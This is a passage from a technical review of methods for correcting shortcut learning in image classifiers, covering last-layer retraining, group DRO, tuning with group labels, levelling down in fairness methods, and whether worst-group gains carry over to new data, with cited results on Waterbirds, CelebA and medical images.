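Last-layer retraining can work only if the useful features reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard these features in earlier layers. Retraining on features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

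Part of the gain credited to these methods comes from tuning. With ordinary training, Idrissi and colleagues got worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA by choosing the settings and stopping point that maximized it on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

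### Few examples and missing labels

Those validation sets contained enough cases from the small groups to make tuning worthwhile. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set and warned that tuning would be noisier otherwise. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder conditions, with only eight training images and two validation images for each small group in most tasks. They measured worst-group accuracy on much larger test sets.

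| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's image colour | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Every method helped on the follicle task, which used its original data, with at least 93 training images per group. The method in the last column adds altered training images that break the link between shortcut and label, and needs no group labels. It did best overall, but in another version of the cancer task it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, so their results don't directly contradict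 the earlier ones.

Two validation images are far too few for choosing a model. A version that classifies 40% of a group correctly will get both images right 16% of the time and appear perfect on that group.

Methods described as working without group labels often still use them for tuning. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the images the first got wrong. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it among the methods that need group labels in the validation data. According to *SAGE* (2026), its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them. Newer methods depend less on group labels. *SAGE* lists DISC, which uses none, at 88.7% on Waterbirds, four points below last-layer retraining.

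Balancing can also fail when there are many groups. In tests with up to 81 groups, Halevy and colleagues found that balancing training batches by group made results worse, as did penalising differences between groups.

Larger models trained on more data don't necessarily avoid shortcuts either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests models that classify images without any training on the task, and concludes that scale alone does not remove the bias. Its tests include CelebA and UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, both tend to match the type of car.

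### Levelling down

Methods that aim to close the gap between groups, instead of raising the lowest score, can level down by making results worse for better-served groups. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that results often got worse for the worse-served group too. When they applied existing fairness methods to CelebA and averaged the results over 13 facial attributes, every method lowered accuracy for both men and women. Standard measures of the gap still improved because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

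The explanation resembles the one for group DRO's failure under standard settings. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so a fairness method has almost no gap between groups to correct in the training data. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, which these methods didn't measure. But anything that damages the network can shrink that gap, because random guessing performs equally well on every group.

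Mittelstadt and colleagues describe another cause. When a method has to equalise sensitivity while keeping accuracy as high as possible, it does best by changing the least certain answers, because this lowers accuracy the least. It therefore turns some negatives into positives in the worse-served group and some positives into negatives in the better-served one. They found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. Reporting only the gap between the groups would hide these changes.

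They object to losses that do not help the worse-served group. That objection would not apply to Group DRO's seven errors for each blond man if the network could not have improved its accuracy on blond men without those errors.

Training for the worst group doesn't reward levelling down, because making a better-served group worse never lowers the highest error. However, it doesn't always prevent it. Errors of 10% and 2% in two groups give the same worst-group score as errors of 10% and 8%. A developer can break such ties by adding a small share of the average error:

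$$\max_g e_g + \lambda \sum_g p_g e_g, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Another available classifier with a lower error in one group and no higher error in any other would make this sum lower. The classifier that minimises the sum therefore has no needless losses. This holds only if training finds the minimum and the errors are measured on cases that the network hasn't memorised.

Zietlow and colleagues' own method uses such cases. During training, it checks each group on held-out images and adds synthetic images for the worst one. With four groups, defined by gender and the attribute to be detected, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with only men and women as groups, accuracy rose by about 0.2 points both overall and in the group with lower accuracy. The gap in sensitivity still grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer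 who judged the method by that gap would have rejected it.

### Do the gains carry over?

The groups a developer chooses for training may not quite match the ones on which the classifier fails. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with mismatched groups on CelebA. They replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant properties, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. This was a fairly easy test because lipstick is closely related to gender.

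Less accurate group labels can remove the benefit. When Delzer and Bender used an algorithm to guess the groups in the second cancer task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, lower than with no correction.

Correcting one shortcut may also do little for accuracy when images change in other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs with shuffled backgrounds. Accuracy improved on objects in front of unfamiliar backgrounds, including paintings, but only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, where the background is not the main difference.

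The medical evidence is thinner. Bissoto and colleagues applied group DRO to one of the groups their search had found in chest X-rays, a group in which pacemakers were common. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They identified these cases from public labels that covered only 200 test images, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 3 points or more, and the gain could be due to chance. The test images also came from the same collection as the training data.

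In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models at new sites, using chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. Correcting demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that did best on that data often did not do best at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

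### When the worst-group score rises

If worst-group accuracy rises on enough fresh cases, the developer can conclude that the classifier now does better in the worst of the measured groups, on data of that kind. The developer needs every group's accuracy before and after the special training to tell whether accuracy fell for any group. They also need to compare the classifier with an ordinary model tuned on the same group labels to tell whether the special training caused the improvement.

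Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues reached 82.9% by balancing only blond and dark hair in training, using gender labels to choose the settings but not to train the network. Group DRO reached 86.9%. A classifier that predicts "blond" more often will get more blond men right even if it still relies on gender. Changing only the suspected shortcut is a more direct test. If pasting a bird onto a different background changes the answer, the network is still using the background.
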